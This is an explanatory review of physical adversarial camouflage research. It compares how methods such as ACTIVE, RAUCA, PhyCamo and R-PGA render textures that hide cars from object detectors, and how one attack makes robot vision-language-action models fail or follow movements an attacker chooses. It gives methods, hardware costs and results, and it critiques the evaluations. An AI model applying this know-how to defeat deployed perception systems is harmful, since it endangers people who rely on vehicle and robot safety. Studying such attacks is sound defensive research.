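Because this rule is simple, the network needs few colours to learn it. DTA's training set used 50 random colours. Suryanto and colleagues used grey and the eight extreme colours of the RGB range, which cut the training set from 281,250 images to 50,625 and the training time from 20.4 hours to 3.7 on one V100 GPU. Accuracy on 50 colours outside the training set stayed almost the same. All the training images showed a car from 5 metres away and 15° above the horizontal, and the texture optimisation used the same camera positions. The tests used distances of up to 15 metres and angles of up to 45°.

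ACTIVE's other change is triplanar mapping, which places a repeating square pattern on any shape:

1. Use the depth of each pixel to find the matching point on the car in three dimensions.
2. Compute the direction that the surface faces there.
3. Find the axis closest to that direction, and drop the point's coordinate along it.
4. Divide the other two coordinates by the size of the pattern, and use the remainders to look up a colour.

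Suppose a point on a door lies at (1.3, 0.4, 0.9) metres and the door faces mainly along the second axis. Dropping the second coordinate leaves 1.3 and 0.9. If the pattern repeats every 0.5 metres, dividing each number by 0.5 leaves remainders of 0.3 and 0.4. The colour therefore comes from 60% of the way across the pattern and 80% of the way up.

The method needs no car-specific texture map, so an attacker can optimise one pattern on five cars at once and then apply it to others. However, every panel repeats the same 64-by-64-texel pattern, so the attacker can't design one part for the bonnet and another for the doors.

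For the physical test, Suryanto and colleagues 3D-printed two 1:10 scale models of a Tesla Model 3, one plain and one camouflaged, and photographed each 240 times with a phone. Camouflage lowered YOLOv3's AP from 90.83% to 8.75% and the newer YOLOv7's from 95.00% to 48.75%. They didn't print a car with a random pattern, which in simulation had lowered YOLOv3's AP by about 20 points, so optimisation may not account for the whole drop.

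RAUCA (2024) extends the imitation to weather and changing light with a network that extracts features of the surrounding scene. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with ACTIVE in six simulated conditions, including fog and darkness. Averaged over six detectors, AP was 22.56% with RAUCA and 23.76% with ACTIVE. A later version, RAUCA-E2E, optimises the car's texture map directly to reduce sampling errors, and reached 13.33%. More accurate texture mapping may therefore have helped more than modelling the weather, although the two versions could differ in other ways.

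### Combining two renderers

An attacker can also use a realistic renderer for everything except the texture. In *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) render the street and the unpainted parts of the car in the driving simulator CARLA, and the painted parts in PyTorch3D, which supplies gradients. They combine the two images with a mask, as for a flat patch. To make the mask, they turn off all directional lights, render the car in two shades of grey, and separate the shades with a brightness threshold. With the lights on, a highlight on the darker shade could look like the lighter one.

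The realistic images don't depend on the texture, so the researchers rendered all 6,336 training images in advance and needed only an RTX 3080, a consumer graphics card, for the optimisation. But the simple renderer still draws the texture, so the optimisation never includes reflections that would hide it on a real car. The researchers used random changes in brightness and contrast as a substitute.

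Liu and colleagues also corrected the texture map by hand. An unsuitable map stretches the pattern on curved panels, so a flat print doesn't match the rendered car. Starting from the middle of each panel, they moved the map's points until the modelling program showed as little stretching as possible. They could then print the pattern flat and stick it onto an existing car.

They tested the result on a 1:20 Chevrolet Impala that turned on a platform in front of a phone. These are the shares of video frames in which each detector found the car:

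| Version | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | SSD | DETR | DINO | DDQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 81.8% | 62.5% | 84.1% | 80.7% | 58.0% | 78.4% |
| Full method | 9.1% | 1.1% | 70.5% | 20.5% | 12.5% | 14.8% |
| Without the realistic renderer | 50.0% | 78.4% | 77.3% | 39.8% | 31.8% | 28.4% |
| Without the corrected map | 45.5% | 79.5% | 81.8% | 47.7% | 31.8% | 23.9% |

Leaving out either step raised the average detection rate by about 30 percentage points, from 21% to 51% or 52%. Few physical tests change one part of the rendering at a time, as this one does. But the test was small, since all the percentages are consistent with counts out of 88 frames, and those frames show one car on one turntable. Oddly, YOLOv3 also detected the car more often with either incomplete camouflage than with none.

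Chen and colleagues' attack on robot arms also combines two renderers, the robot simulator MuJoCo and the differentiable renderer Nvdiffrast. At each step, MuJoCo passes the object's pose, the camera's position and the lighting settings to Nvdiffrast, which draws the object. The updated texture then goes back to MuJoCo for the next step.

The two renderers have to agree closely. When Chen and colleagues did not match the lights, OpenVLA's failure rate in simulation fell from 88.1% to 76.8%. Without matching position and viewpoint, it fell to 65.8%. Drawing the whole scene in Nvdiffrast gave a failure rate of 84.6% and took about 24.8 seconds per step instead of 7.2 on an A100 graphics processor. The pasting itself did little harm, since OpenVLA's failure rate rose by at most 1.2 points on the combined images without any attack.

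The table shows failure rates averaged over four sets of tasks. In the last column, the attack tried to steer the robot towards chosen movements, but the figure is still the task failure rate.

| Robot model | No attack | Attack to disrupt | Attack to steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24.1% | 88.1% | 90.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 76.0% | 79.3% |
| π0 | 4.6% | 71.8% | 73.3% |
| π0.5 | 2.8% | 69.3% | 71.2% |

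The highest rate on any set was 96.7%. Matching two renderers to each other makes the gradient useful but doesn't make their images look like photographs.

### Filling in new surroundings

*PhyCamo* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varies the images around the car and keeps the renderer unchanged. It shrinks a scene and uses a diffusion model to fill in the space around it, as though the camera had moved back. It also randomly changes the brightness. This avoids having to collect new scenes from a simulator, but it doesn't change how light falls on the texture.

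Their loss is also unusual because it targets internal features as well as the detector's boxes. The optimiser moves the features of the camouflaged car's image away from those of the ordinary car and towards those of the same road with no car.

Zhang and colleagues put the textures on a 1:64 scale model Audi. Their camouflage hid the car from YOLOv3 in 75.2% of cases, compared with 52.5% for camouflage made with ACTIVE's loss. (The paper's text also gives an average of 90.3%, which doesn't match its table of physical results.) They used the same older mesh renderer for both, so better rendering can't explain the 23-point gain. It is unclear whether the new surroundings explain it, because the researchers credit them in part but also say that they controlled the training datasets across methods. They acknowledge that their method can't handle the way a texture blurs as the camera moves away.

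### Scenes rebuilt from photographs

All these methods start from an artist-made 3D model. An attacker can instead photograph a real object and reconstruct it. A neural radiance field (NeRF) does this with a neural network that gives the colour and density at any point in space, seen from any direction. Rendering is slow because, for each pixel, software queries the network at many points along a line from the camera. Huang and colleagues used a faster, related method to produce their printed objects.

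Gaussian splatting replaces the network with a large number of soft, coloured blobs:

1. Photograph the object from many sides. Software works out where each camera stood and finds a rough cloud of points on the surface.
2. Put a blob at each point, with its own position, size, orientation, opacity and colour.
3. To draw a view, flatten each blob onto the image and blend the blobs from front to back.
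4. Compare the result with the photograph from that position, and adjust the blobs by gradient descent to reduce the difference.

The blobs are called Gaussians because they fade from the centre like a bell curve. If blob $i$ has colour $c_i$ and covers the pixel with opacity $\alpha_i$, the pixel's colour is

$$C = \sum_i c_i\, \alpha_i \prod_{j<i}(1 - \alpha_j)$$

Suppose a white blob (colour 1) with opacity 0.6 lies in front of a grey blob (colour 0.4) with opacity 0.5, on a black background. The pixel's value is $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.68$. Its gradient is 0.6 with respect to the front blob's colour and 0.2 with respect to the rear blob's, so an attack can adjust both colours directly.

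### A different texture for every view

In ordinary Gaussian splatting, a blob's colour also depends on the direction it is seen from. This lets the reconstruction reproduce reflections, which move across a surface as the camera moves. A simplified version for one horizontal angle $\theta$ is

$$c(\theta) = k_0 + k_1 \sin\theta$$

An attacker who optimises both numbers can give the blob a different colour in each view. With $k_0 = k_1 = 0.5$, it looks light from 45° to the right (0.85) and dark from 45° to the left (0.15). This helps the attack in simulation if the detector misses the car more easily with a light panel in one view and a dark panel in the other. In the earlier two-view example, a single texture had to compromise because one value had gradients of 3 and −2. View-dependent colour removes that conflict, but a printed sticker has only one colour, perhaps the middle value of 0.5,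 which the optimiser never tested in either view.

Lou and colleagues found this problem in PGA, their earlier attack with Gaussian splatting. R-PGA prevents it by storing the material and the light separately. Each blob has a base colour, a roughness, a metallic value and a facing direction. A panoramic image records the light arriving from all around, and a further term accounts for light that bounces off other surfaces. A standard shading formula combines these into the rendered colour. The attack changes only the base colour, which is the same from every direction, and can change the light by swapping in a different panorama.

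Separating paint from light is difficult because a dark area could be dark paint or a shadow. When the researchers tried it on a whole outdoor scene, the reconstruction failed because too few photographs covered the edges. They therefore reconstruct only the object and use an image-translation model to relight the original background to match. That model was trained on images from the CARLA simulator, so the method still partly depends on simulation.

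The attacker needs photographs from many sides, with stickers marking the area to be camouflaged. The optimisation ran for 20,000 steps on a machine with four RTX 3090 graphics cards. It sampled a condition more often if the attack kept failing under it.

In the simulated test, the textures reduced average AP over six detectors to 6.77%, compared with 13.33% for RAUCA-E2E, the best competing method. Lou and colleagues report a gain of 6.56%, but the difference is 6.56 percentage points, or about half of the AP that remained under RAUCA-E2E. The textures had much less effect on two larger vision models, DINO and GLIP, which kept an AP of 74.2% and 67.5%.

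The physical test used printed stickers on a 1:24 Audi Q5 and about 1,200 photographs per method, taken from 20 to 50 cm away. AP was 28.40% with R-PGA and 34.52% with RAUCA-E2E. The reported gain of 6.12%, again in percentage points, is over RAUCA-E2E. R-PGA's lead over the strongest rival, ACTIVE, which scored 32.83%, was 4.43 points.

### How much better rendering explains

In ACTIVE's ablation tests, YOLOv3's AP averaged 59% without triplanar mapping or random changes to the finished image's scale, position, brightness and contrast. The mapping alone lowered AP to 46%, the random changes alone lowered it to 41%, and both together lowered it to 24%. The random changes are plain EOT and need no better renderer, yet they lowered AP slightly more than the mapping. The choice of loss made a difference of at most six points.

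In R-PGA's ablation tests, rendering mattered more than the extra sampling of hard conditions. Average AP rose from 6.77% to 12.61% without the separation of material and light, to 10.73% without the relit backgrounds, and to 9.68% without the extra sampling. These tests were all simulated, and Lou and colleagues' results on real photographs differed. The table shows YOLOv3's AP on those photographs, including results for GRAC, another recent attack, which models light and also reweights gradients.

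| Attack | Simulated | Real, strong light | Real, normal light | Real, low light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 52.5% | 90.9% | 91.3% | 91.7% |
| DTA | 34.6% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 90.7% |
| ACTIVE | 19.3% | 34.7% | 24.3% | 39.6% |
| GRAC | 15.2% | 61.4% | 45.0% | 81.6% |
| Liang and colleagues | 12.1% | 63.5% | 23.5% | 81.5% |
| RAUCA-E2E | 11.2% | 36.1% | 22.1% | 45.3% |
| R-PGA | 2.3% | 30.3% | 18.5% | 36.4% |

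The detector found the simulated views harder even without camouflage, so the rankings are more informative than the drop between columns. Liang and colleagues' attack improves how gradients from different views are combined, not the renderer. It beat ACTIVE in simulation and matched it on the toy car in normal light, but fell far behind in strong or low light. The better optimisation apparently carried over to the toy car only in normal light. GRAC complicates this explanation, because it models light and still did badly in the same conditions.

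Better rendering therefore seems to explain much of an attack's resistance to changes in light, and Liu and colleagues' turntable test is further evidence that rendering matters. It doesn't explain all the gains on real objects, since Zhang and colleagues improved their results with the old renderer. A large improvement in simulation can also be much smaller outdoors. R-PGA led ACTIVE by 17 points on simulated images but by 4 on photographs.

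These groups all tested toy cars, at scales from 1:10 to 1:64, rather than full-size ones. The stickers or 3D prints they used may reflect light quite differently from the metallic paint that hid FCA's texture in Unreal Engine. If so, the toy cars are a poor test of the reflections that the newer renderers were built to reproduce.
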